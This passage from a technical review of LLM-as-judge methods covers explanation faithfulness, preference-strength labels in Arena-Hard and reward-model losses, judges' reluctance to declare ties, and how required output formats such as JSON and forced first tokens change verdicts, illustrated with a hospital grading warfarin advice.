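| No cited evidence | 0.683 (0.041) | 0.374 (0.026) | 0.509 (0.022) | 0.561 (0.032) |
| No matching to the human distribution | 0.657 (0.060) | 0.340 (0.021) | 0.491 (0.023) | 0.504 (0.019) |

Agreement fell in all twelve comparisons, but the standard errors are large. If the errors are independent, only the drop from removing distribution matching on WebNLG is more than twice its standard error. Removing the evidence lowered agreement the least on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05, so the main reason to require citations is auditing.

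Calibration alone doesn't explain the system's advantage on essays. On ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o-mini reached a kappa of 0.46 when it gave one overall score, 0.54 after the same calibration, and 0.71 with the full system. The advantage was small for summaries, and with only 100 calibration examples the calibrated overall score did better than the full system.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement, not faithfulness, but their design makes one step of the grading transparent. A fixed calculation turns the judge's marks into the final score, so an auditor can change a mark from 2 to 0 and see exactly how the score changes. The design doesn't make it any clearer why the judge gave a 2.

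Citations only partly help answer that question. A judge could correctly quote B's statement that the combination is usually fine and count it as evidence of accurate advice. *GRACE* (2026), a project on legal reasoning, notes that matching a quotation to the text proves the quotation is real, but not that the reasoning built on it is sound.

### Grading the explanations themselves

Other researchers check whether an explanation supports its verdict, which is easier to measure than whether it caused the verdict. Explanations usually pass this check even when the verdict is wrong, so a coherent explanation is poor evidence that the verdict is correct. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, gave annotators judges' explanations without the question or the responses, and asked which verdict each one implied. When the judge's verdict was wrong, annotators inferred that wrong verdict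 from 87% of the explanations and the right one from 2%.

Comparing the AI explanations with human ones was more informative. By an automatic measure, explanations for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39% of the human annotators' reasoning, and those for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23%. A hospital that has a pharmacist's written reasons for some pairs can make the same comparison.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded explanations only when the judge's verdict was right. The wrong answer in each pair contained a planted error, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked whether the judge's explanation identified what was wrong or merely restated the verdict. On a set of hard pairs, the share of good explanations ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking is very uncertain because Gemini's 95% interval runs from 11% to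 78%.

Grading explanations only when the verdict is right can also make a weak judge look better than it is. GPT-4o-mini scored 75% on this measure, but it gave both a right verdict and a good explanation for only about 20% of all hard pairs.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges on the reasons they give. The judges look for citations of documents that newer ones have replaced, and they get credit only if they name the right document and say it was replaced. By that standard, a judge that rejected response B for being too long wouldn't get credit for catching the dangerous advice.

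A second model auditing the first one's reasons can probably check whether an explanation mentions bleeding, but its opinion on whether bleeding was the real reason is weak evidence. The checker that Li and colleagues used had a specific error to look for, and it agreed with a human on 92% of a sample of 120 explanations, although the human could see its labels. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports much worse results for judges asked whether models' stated reasons for denying a request were correct. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones with a score of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

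### What an auditor can infer

An auditor can treat an explanation as a set of claims to check. If the judge writes that response A never mentions bleeding when it does, someone should review the verdict, whether or not the false claim affected it. An accurate quotation confirms that the passage exists, and if a program calculates the score from the judge's marks, the auditor can see how much each mark counted.

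An explanation that credits B's table suggests that formatting may be influencing the judge, but this still needs to be tested, as Qwen's comments on ethnicity show. A sensible reason such as "A warns of bleeding" is weaker evidence that the judge is sound, because a judge that chose A because of its position could have written the same thing.

To test whether the judge's stated reason affected its verdicts, a hospital could take 100 pairs of responses in which the judge praised the winner's warning about bleeding, delete the warning, and run the judge again. It should also rerun the unedited pairs, since some verdicts change by chance. If 60 verdicts changed after the deletion and five changed in the unedited rerun, the warning clearly mattered. If only six changed after the deletion, the warning probably mattered little, although a response with several strengths can lose one and still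 win.

The hospital can also use the same pairs to find influences that the explanations omit. It can remove the headings and tables, or swap the order of the responses, and count how many verdicts change when the explanation never mentioned formatting or order.

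## Whether preference-strength labels add information

The verdict "A significantly better" gives a developer the preferred response and an estimate of how much better it is. The developer can give such a verdict more weight than "A slightly better", or send only the slight preferences to a person for review. Both uses assume that the label reflects the actual size of the difference in quality.

Different uses of preference-strength labels assume that the labels measure different things. If two answers to a question about warfarin are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, the difference is tiny, but nobody would doubt which is better. If two answers give opposite advice about a rare drug and the judge doesn't know which is right, the difference is large, but the judge's choice is close to a guess. A judge might print "slightly better" for both pairs, meaning a small difference in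 the first and low certainty in the second. A developer who gives strong verdicts extra weight needs labels that measure the size of the difference, while one who sends weak verdicts to a pharmacist needs labels that measure certainty.

### Strength labels from people

Graded comparisons are much older than AI judges. *An Analysis of Variance for Paired Comparisons*, published by Henry Scheffé in 1952, describes a method for experiments in which people compare two items and mark how strongly they prefer one on a scale, for example one with seven points. The method estimates a score for each item and the effect of presenting an item first.

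Language model developers later collected the same kind of data for training. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and marked it as significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) has three degrees of strength in each direction.

Both companies used these labels to train reward models. A reward model gives each response a number, and training raises the number for the response that people preferred, $r_w$, relative to the number for the other one, $r_l$. The usual loss, which training tries to make small, is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Meta added strength as a margin, $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

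$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

In words, the preferred response must be ahead by a required distance before the loss becomes small. NVIDIA's version uses strength as a weight, $d$:

$$L_{\text{weight}} = -d \, \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Here a strong preference has the same effect as repeating the example several times. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart when a strong preference has a margin or a weight of 3.

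| Current lead of the preferred response | No strength | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (ranked wrongly) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The margin keeps pushing the two scores apart after the reward model's ranking matches the label, because a small lead isn't enough. The weight matters most while the ranking still contradicts the label, which makes the weighted loss more vulnerable to mistaken strong labels. If an annotator marks the dangerous response B as significantly better and the reward model correctly disagrees, the weight triples the push in the wrong direction, while the margin increases it by only about a third.

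Strength labels from people seem to carry information. Meta's reward model agreed with its annotators much more often when they had marked one response "significantly better" than when they had marked it "negligibly better". But instructions that work for people may not work for AI judges. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B the guidelines NVIDIA wrote for its annotators, and asked for a verdict without an explanation. Both judges showed severe position bias, and the spread of their probabilities did not correlate with how much the human annotators disagreed.

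### Arena-Hard's five labels

The judge in the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark uses preference-strength labels. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark, which consists of 500 difficult questions selected from real conversations with chatbots. For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314. The judge first writes its own answer, then chooses one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, about equal, B slightly better or B significantly better.

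The judge sees every pair in both orders, so each model receives 1,000 verdicts. These go into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score $s$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}.$$

If every comparison involves the same baseline, each chatbot's fitted score depends only on its win rate against that baseline. For example, a chatbot that wins one third of its comparisons gets a score 0.69 below the baseline's, because $\log(\tfrac{1}{3} / \tfrac{2}{3}) = -0.69$. Strength labels can therefore affect the scores only by changing how much each verdict counts.

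Li and colleagues wanted a strong loss to count against a chatbot more than a slight one. The size of the extra weight can change the result. A chatbot with six slight wins and four strong losses against the baseline, like chatbot X in the earlier example, comes out ahead if a strong loss counts the same as a slight win, but behind if it counts twice as much.

| How the verdicts count | Calculation | Win rate |
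|---|---|---|
| All equally | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Strong verdicts twice | 6 / (6 + 8) | 43% |
| Strong verdicts three times | 6 / (6 + 12) | 33% |
| As evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 | (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0) / 10 | 45% |

With the same verdicts from the judge, the chatbot beats the baseline under the first rule and loses to it under the other three. Other users of the benchmark score the labels in their own ways. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists results on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, the spacing that results from averaging two evenly spaced five-level verdicts. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses Arena-Hard's judge prompt and counts a tie as half a win. It separately reports how often the judge chose each label, as a check on how decisive the judge was.

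Weights also affect the result when swapping the order of the responses changes the winner. Suppose the judge outputs "A significantly better" when A comes first and "B slightly better" when B comes first. Zheng and colleagues would call this a tie. If strong verdicts count three times, A gets three wins and one loss. That is an improvement if the strong label reflects a real advantage, but not if the judge merely gave a higher rating to whichever response it read first.

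An earlier post by the same team, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), calls the heavier penalty for big losses effective in separating models. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 models, meaning that the confidence intervals of their scores didn't overlap, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench. But the two benchmarks also differ in their questions, number of questions and kind of grading, so the comparison can't show how much the labels contributed.

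Weighting verdicts by strength adds noise if the labels are uninformative. Suppose a judge labels a random half of 1,000 independent verdicts as strong. Counting the strong ones three times would not change the expected win rate, but the measured win rate would be as noisy as one from only 800 unweighted verdicts.

### One judge's "significantly" is another's "slightly"

Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Claude labelled one response significantly better much less often than GPT-4-Turbo did. When both judges identified an error in a coding or mathematics answer, GPT-4-Turbo tended to penalise it heavily, while Claude tended to treat it as minor.

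Two judges can pick the same winners but produce different scores if they label preference strength differently. If strong verdicts count three times as much as slight ones, a chatbot that wins three comparisons slightly, loses two slightly and loses five badly has a win rate of 3 / (3 + 2 + 15), or 15%. A judge that picked the same winners but called every difference slight would give it 30%.

The two judges' scores differed in this direction. The open model Yi-34B scored 23.1 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 46.6 with Claude, and Starling-7B scored 23.0 and 45.0. GPT-4-Turbo's ranking also agreed better with the human ranking, by 89.1% to 66.7% on a measure that counts only confident differences between models. Claude's reluctance to use the strong labels may explain part of this, but Claude also missed some errors and gave higher scores to other Claude models.

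The two judges' labels were at most one step apart in 80% of cases. This is limited evidence of close agreement, because a step is a quarter of the scale and two judges choosing among the five labels at random would be within one step of each other 52% of the time.

A hospital that replaces its judge therefore can't assume that "significantly better" still means the same thing. It could have the old and new judges grade the same few hundred pairs and compare how often each uses the strong labels. Examples in the prompt might also help fix the meaning. In the full warfarin prompt, the hospital could state that a response is significantly better if the other contains advice that could cause serious harm, and slightly better if the two differ only in clarity.

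### What strength adds to a ranking

Strength labels can help most when the baseline is so good that nearly every model loses to it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a study of which baseline to use, provides evidence of this. For each of the 750 questions in Arena-Hard's second version, five judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, each compared every pair of answers from 22 models. Their 866,250 verdicts, on a scale from −2 (a clear loss) to 2 (a clear win), make up most of the public dataset 900K-Judgements.

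When the baseline was OpenAI's o3, no other model beat it on about 500 of the 750 questions, so recording only who won would not distinguish the other models on those questions. On the remaining third, dividing the models into those that beat o3 and those that didn't could separate only about half of all pairs, or roughly 17% of pairs across the whole benchmark.

Yet when two models were each compared with o3, they received different verdicts in 45% of cases. Most of these differences must therefore have come from finer distinctions, such as between a tie and a slight loss or between a slight loss and a clear one. The judges did use the scale, but this doesn't show that they used it well, because a judge that chose between "slightly" and "significantly" at random would also give many pairs of models different verdicts.

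Don-Yehiya and colleagues also estimated how many fewer questions an evaluation could use with strength labels. Suppose model X is clearly better than the baseline on one question, while model Y is clearly worse. On another question, X is slightly better and Y ties. A sign test, which uses only which model did better, counts each question as one point for X. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives the first question more weight because the gap between X and Y is four steps instead of one.

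In one case studied, 54% of questions separate X and Y, and X does better on 55% of those. For an 80% chance of detecting X's advantage, the sign test needs 1,143 questions. In a simulation, the Wilcoxon test needed 930, or 19% fewer. Both tests need more questions than the benchmark contains.

The saving depends on stronger assumptions about the data, including that the size of a gap is meaningful. The researchers didn't rely on this for their rankings. Both methods first convert the verdicts to wins, ties and losses, so a clear win counts the same as a slight one.

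### Two, three or five labels

Offering more labels could make a judge worse at picking the winner, since it has more to decide at once. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B two labels (A or B), three (A, B or a tie) or five (a tie and two strengths of preference for each response). They ran each prompt with the responses in both orders and combined the probabilities.

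The table shows accuracy on single pairs and, for MT-Bench, the squared error. Accuracy on MT-Bench again covers only the pairs on which the human graders were unanimous. The squared error, where lower is better, covers all 1,814 pairs and compares the judge's prediction with the average human vote, so a judge does best by predicting an even split when people are evenly divided. Each cell lists the result with a brief explanation, then the result without one.

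| Judge and number of labels | RewardBench accuracy | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two | 88.6%, 90.5% | 87.3%, 85.9% | 0.136, 0.101 |
| GPT-4o, three | 88.9%, 90.4% | 86.6%, 85.4% | 0.132, 0.097 |
| GPT-4o, five | 88.8%, 89.5% | 84.7%, 85.8% | 0.129, 0.087 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two | 74.2%, 68.6% | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.126, 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 73.2%, 66.3% | 78.1%, 70.8% | 0.155, 0.155 |
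| Llama-3.1-8B, five | 70.0%, 58.5% | 77.1%, 64.8% | 0.142, 0.153 |

The paper concludes that two labels work best overall. This is clear for Llama, whose accuracy was 3 to 12 percentage points lower with five labels. The number of labels mattered much less for GPT-4o. Its largest drop was 2.6 points, and five labels did slightly better than two in one of the four comparisons.

On MT-Bench, where people often disagreed, GPT-4o's squared error was lowest, at 0.087, with five labels and no explanation. That is 36% lower than the 0.136 it got with two labels and an explanation, but most of the improvement came from dropping the explanation, which by itself lowered the error to 0.101. On RewardBench, where every pair has a definite winner, switching from two labels to five without an explanation raised GPT-4o's error from 0.077 to 0.106.

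The researchers' way of combining the labels also limits what the experiment can show about strength. They gave the five labels values from 2 to −2. If $X$ is the value of the judge's label, the prediction is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{\mathbb{E}|X| + \operatorname{sd}(X)},$$

where the averages and the standard deviation are over the judge's probabilities in both orders. A judge that is completely certain of "A slightly better" gets 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. One that is certain of "A significantly better" gets 2 / (2 + 0), which is also 1. The formula treats both as a certain win for A.

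Strength matters mainly when the judge gives some probability to each response being better. If it is certain of "A significantly better" in one order and "B slightly better" in the other, the values are 2 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, and the prediction is 0.5 / (1.5 + 1.5), or about 0.17, a weak preference for A. With only two labels, the verdicts would cancel out. The experiment tested whether strength helps to resolve such conflicts and found no consistent benefit. It didn't test whether people see smaller differences between responses when the judge chooses "slightly" than when it chooses "significantly".

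The result also doesn't directly contradict Arena-Hard's design. Wang and colleagues point out that they measured agreement on individual pairs, while Arena-Hard's developers measured agreement on the ranking of models. Over 500 questions, random errors in picking winners partly cancel out, and information about the size of wins could make up for the remaining errors. A developer might reasonably use five labels to rank two chatbots but only two labels to pick the better of two answers.

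### Neutral verdicts that judges don't use

A scale with strength labels usually has a tie option in the middle, but AI judges often fail to use it. In Tapwal and colleagues' study, for example, judges given the plain prompt never declared a tie, although people rated nearly all the pairs they checked as ties.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how LLM judges choose between responses of nearly equal quality. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each, in random order each time. They also scored each response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two responses in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

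On average, a judge departed from its most common verdict on a pair in 13.6% of comparisons. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight pairs, but on another eight it departed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time. In the worst case, the most common verdict appeared in only 22 of the 50 runs.

The judges were allowed to declare a tie, although Yagubyan describes their choices as forced and says this exaggerates differences in quality. On three pairs, GPT-4.1-mini usually declared a tie, while GPT-4o-mini usually picked a winner. The two judges apparently applied different standards for how close two responses must be to count as equal. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude had the same problem with "significantly better".

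Position bias also caused some of the reversals, since the order of the responses varied between runs. Two responses with similar scores may still differ in quality. These responses averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the better one to score higher. A direct comparison can detect a real difference that the scores miss, as GPT-5's comparisons did for most of the tied pairs described at the start.

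Repeating the comparison gives a measure of certainty that doesn't depend on the judge's choice of words. A judge that prefers A in 48 of 50 runs has a more stable preference than one that prefers it in 27. But repetition takes many calls. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% took 11 verdicts. A reliable "slightly better" label would need only one call to flag a close pair. Yagubyan's judges had no such label, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used it on the pairs where their verdicts were unstable.

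Lowering the temperature to zero cut departures from the usual verdict to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. This makes results easier to reproduce, but the responses are still just as close in quality. A developer who runs a judge once at temperature zero on a close pair will see one verdict and no sign that it could easily have gone the other way.

Xu found that judges also underuse neutral verdicts in fact-checking. The judges could rule that the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, four judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, ruled for one side in 59% to 64% of cases when the prompt only named the four verdicts. They still did so in 21% to 48% of cases when the prompt explained when to use the "conflicting" verdict, told them not to choose a side in such cases and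 gave three examples.

Failing to notice conflicting evidence doesn't fully explain why judges wrongly choose a side. When Xu asked in a fresh session whether the evidence pointed both ways, two of the judges said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly chosen a side, but for less than 12% of those on which they had chosen correctly. Asking separately whether the evidence is mixed may therefore catch cases that the verdict misses.

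A judge can report high confidence in a one-sided verdict even when the evidence is mixed. In one case, the evidence refuted the claim that face masks cause hypoxia in healthy people, but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older judges ruled that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average stated confidence of 0.96. A judge could similarly label one response "significantly better" when experts are divided on the pair.

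The comparison with strength labels is loose, because conflicting evidence about a claim isn't the same as two equally good responses. Xu also took the labels from the dataset without having people confirm them. Still, the gap between the two prompts suggests that it is worth defining a tie instead of just allowing one. The full warfarin prompt could say that two responses are about equal if a pharmacist would be content for a patient to receive either.

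### Whether strong verdicts are more reliable

If strength labels measure certainty, AI judges should reverse "significantly better" verdicts less often than "slightly better" ones when the order of the responses is swapped, and human graders should disagree with the "significantly better" verdicts less often. These experiments don't settle whether either is true.

The nearest evidence comes from judges' scores and probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues found that the order of the responses affected GPT-4's results much less when its two scores were at least three points apart. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of human votes with the spread of the judge's probabilities over A, B and a tie, on 961 MT-Bench pairs that more than one person had judged. For GPT-4o the correlation was 0.19 with an explanation and 0.27 without one, so the judge was slightly less certain where people disagreed.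 For Llama-3.1-8B there was no correlation.

They also measured how far a judge's prediction moved when they swapped the responses, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. On MT-Bench, with explanations, GPT-4o's predictions moved by an average of 0.11 with two labels and 0.19 with five. Llama's moved by 0.31 with two labels, 0.62 with three and 0.46 with five. More labels didn't make these judges steadier. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's average shift also rose, from 0.09 to 0.14, but the average squared shift, which gives large changes more weight, stayed at about 0.08, so the extra labels seem to have added mostly small changes. These averages combine strong and slight verdicts, so they don't show whether the strong ones reversed less often.

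The data that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe can't be used to answer the question either. Their total corresponds to one verdict per judge on each pair of responses, so there are no verdicts on the same pair in the opposite order to compare. Their human ranking comes from models' overall scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous responses, and not from votes on the same responses. But the data could show whether the other four judges are more likely to choose the same winner when one judge gives a strong verdict.

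In Arena-Hard, the judge labels each pair twice, which provides the verdicts needed to test for order effects. A researcher would have to keep the two labels separate, because on a scale like Stanford AIMS Lab's, an average of 0.5 can come from two ties or from two strong verdicts for opposite sides.

A hospital could run the test on its own judge. Suppose it takes 400 pairs that several pharmacists have judged, runs each pair in both orders and groups the pairs by the label from the first run. The results might look like this:

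| Label in the first run | Pairs | Different winner in the second run | Winner matches most pharmacists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 150 | 6 (4%) | 140 (93%) |
| Slightly better | 200 | 50 (25%) | 136 (68%) |
| About equal | 50 | – | – |

With these numbers, the hospital could accept the strong verdicts and send the slight ones to a pharmacist. If the two rows had similar percentages, the labels would not help it decide which verdicts to check, and it could simply ask the judge for A or B. The hospital should also repeat the analysis with the pairs grouped by their labels from the second run, in case the judge uses strong labels more often for whichever response comes first.

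Even a good result would justify using the labels only for triage. To justify counting strong verdicts more heavily, the hospital would also need the pharmacists to say how much better each winner was, since they could all agree on a winner that is better only because the other response has a spelling mistake. A large difference may also have nothing to do with danger. A judge could call a response significantly better because it is far more thorough, and a weight of three would triple the reward for thoroughness. If the hospital wants to weight verdicts because some mistakes could kill a patient, a separate yes/no criterion for dangerous advice measures that danger more directly.

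## How the required output format changes the verdict

With most AI judges, a program has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. Suppose the program that handles the warfarin pair looks for a letter in double brackets, but the judge writes only "Response A is the safer answer." The program can query the judge again, leave the pair out or enter a default verdict. A default is the riskiest choice because it later looks like a verdict the judge gave.

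Yang and colleagues had two judges debate each pair for up to three rounds of rebuttal. If the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded A, and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. In the best case, the final decisions were 32 percentage points more accurate than the first-round ones. But the program saved neither the replies nor a list of the verdicts it had failed to read, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs, but the program can't read 30% of its verdicts. If A is the correct answer half the time, recording A for the unreadable verdicts gives an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71%. A second round that only made the verdicts readable would then raise the measured accuracy by nine points.

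### Brackets, JSON and single tokens

A prompt can make the verdict easy to find in three common ways. It can let the judge write freely and ask for a label in brackets at the end, as Zheng and colleagues' prompt does. It can ask for a JSON object with fixed fields, as the full warfarin prompt does. Or it can allow only a single token, such as A or B.

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested whether 37 models, many of them small, followed formatting instructions on 15 examples. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put the verdict in brackets and included a valid JSON object somewhere in the reply. Few consistently returned only JSON, and asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in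 field names. The researchers made their program tolerate such errors so that they could keep the model in the test.

A developer can also enforce a format. In constrained decoding, software rules out every token that would break the format before the model picks the next one. If $V$ is the set of tokens that the format permits at that point, the probability of a permitted token $x$ becomes

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \in V} p(y)}$$

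and the probability of every other token becomes zero.

Enforcing the output format can make many more verdicts readable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had judges compare chatbot answers and reply in free text. About 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Gemini's failed replies had reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a verdict, although an explanation normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari thinks the model was repeating itself because its reasoning budget was set to the minimum. When the judges had to use an enforced JSON format, with the explanation still before the verdict, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid. It isn't clear why this worked so well, since a judge could also repeat itself inside a JSON field.

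### When the verdict field comes first

A JSON format also fixes the order in which the judge writes. In the full warfarin prompt, the "explanation" field comes before the "verdict" field. Suppose a developer enforces a format with the fields the other way round and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The reply might be:

```
{"verdict": "B significantly better",
 "explanation": "B is more detailed, but it overlooks the risk of bleeding."}
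```

If the output format requires the verdict first, the judge can't explain its reasoning beforehand, even when the prompt includes the instruction "First explain". A developer who reads only the instructions won't notice the conflict.

A model can also reverse the order without being told to. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, which is meant to make a model reply in JSON. On one reasoning task, the model put the answer before the reason in every reply.

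The order of the output fields can change scores considerably. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) had GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 averaged 3.26 when it gave the score first and 5.34 when it gave its reasons first. The judge had to point out issues in the "reasons" field, so it may have rated the dialogues as worse because it had just listed their faults. A later version's scores hardly changed, averaging 7.69 and 7.54. The researchers didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so the experiment can't show which order was more accurate.

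Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models. Their judges, Qwen2.5-3B and gpt-oss-20b, checked medical and scientific responses against one criterion at a time. Putting the verdict field first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also made the judges more likely to rule in a response's favour, whether or not it deserved that. The verdict-first prompt asked for a "brief" justification, so a shorter explanation may account for part of the difference.

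In seven of the eight settings, another model rated the explanation as supporting the verdict more often when the verdict came first. A judge that writes its explanation to fit a verdict it has already given would produce this result, and the higher rate of support doesn't make the explanation more faithful.

The order in which a judge gives its scores can also matter. *SAS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for grading short exam answers, asks for the overall score before the scores for each step. It reports that models tended to give inflated or biased overall scores when the step scores came first. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, judges were stricter when they wrote more before the verdict. Developers therefore can't assume that either order is always stricter.

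### Forcing a verdict from the first token

Restricting the judge's output to a single verdict token guarantees a readable verdict but removes the explanation. The verdict can also mislead if the judge wasn't about to give one. Suppose its most likely first word is "Let's", with a probability of 0.90, while A has 0.04 and B has 0.02. Allowing only A and B raises their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, which looks like a moderate preference for A. A program that reads the probabilities of A and B and divides each by their total gets the same result.

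Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often this happens and how it affects position bias. They gave pairs of responses, in both orders, to five open judges with up to 8 billion parameters and told the judges to answer with exactly one character. They obtained each verdict in two ways. For the forced reading, they took whichever verdict token was more probable at the start of the reply, even if the judge would have begun with another word. For the generated reading, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary, and took the verdict from the text.

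Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always began with a verdict. On the difficult questions in JudgeBench, the Qwen3 judges did not begin with one in at least one of the two response orders for 12% to 49% of pairs. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the responses swapped order. The last column uses the generated reading only where the judge did not begin with a verdict.

| Judge, benchmark and labels | Began with a verdict in both orders | Verdict changed, forced reading | Verdict changed, generating where needed |
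|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, LLMBar, X/Y | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 99.8% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, JudgeBench, X/Y | 97.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, JudgeBench, 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 66.3% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, JudgeBench, A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
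| Qwen3 8B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |

How often a judge begins with a verdict is hard to predict. For Qwen3 8B, the rate rose by 17 percentage points when the labels changed from X and Y to 1 and 2, and it was 100% on LLMBar, whose comparisons are shorter and less technical.

Villuri and colleagues pooled the 924 pairs on which a Qwen3 judge hadn't begun with a verdict in both orders. Swapping the order changed the forced verdict on 89.7% of these pairs and the generated verdict on 47.5%. On 827 of the 829 pairs where the forced verdict changed, the judge had picked whichever response came first, so the forced verdict mostly reflected a preference for the first position.

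Measured position bias on these pairs therefore differed by 42 points between the two readings, but accuracy hardly changed because the judges were close to guessing with either reading. A judge that always picks the first response is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it averages 50% and its verdict changes whenever the order is swapped. A judge that guesses and sticks to its guess is right in both orders or in neither, so it also averages 50%, but its verdict never changes.

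The contrast is smaller when both measures cover all the pairs. Position bias then changed by at most 22 points. Accuracy differed by at most one point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and labels, and by 6.7 points in the worst. An auditor who uses the forced reading could still seriously overestimate a judge's position bias. The risk is smaller for a developer who averages the probabilities from both orders, because these pairs should mostly come out as near ties.

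Even when a judge gives its verdict first, its explanation sometimes ends up favoring the other response. In a sample of pairs judged this way, this happened about 5% of the time with Qwen3 4B and Phi-3.5-mini, 3% of the time with Qwen3 8B, and never with Llama.

One remedy is to read the judge's first token and let it continue only if it didn't begin with a verdict. In the experiment, this avoided 85.5% of the text generation. The main result comes from one family of small models with reasoning mode off, so the size of the effect may be quite different for today's strongest judges.

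### Does JSON make models reason worse?

Tam and colleagues started a wider dispute about structured output, meaning replies in a fixed format such as JSON. They compared free text with increasingly strict formats on reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, and classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning. On classification, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it restricted the model to the permitted answers.

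They also tested GPT-4o-mini with a newer option that enforces the exact fields. The table shows its accuracy on three reasoning tasks.

| Task | Free text | Format requested in the prompt | JSON mode | Exact fields enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

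The strictest option did better than JSON mode on all three tasks, so strictness alone doesn't explain the losses.

Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, replied for .txt, a company that sells structured-output software. He pointed out that a JSON-mode prompt for the last-letters task never mentioned JSON or named the fields. It only told the model to "use the tool". When he reran the three tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts, the model scored 1 to 4 points higher with enforced structure than without it. On the last-letters task, both runs used the same JSON prompt, which put the reasoning before the answer. The gains are too small to show that enforcement helps, but the results suggest that bad prompts caused much of the original loss.

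Kurt also showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on how the answers are extracted from the replies. Tam and colleagues had used a second language model for this step. Kurt took one set of their recorded free-text replies and extracted the answers in three ways. Accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the second model and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

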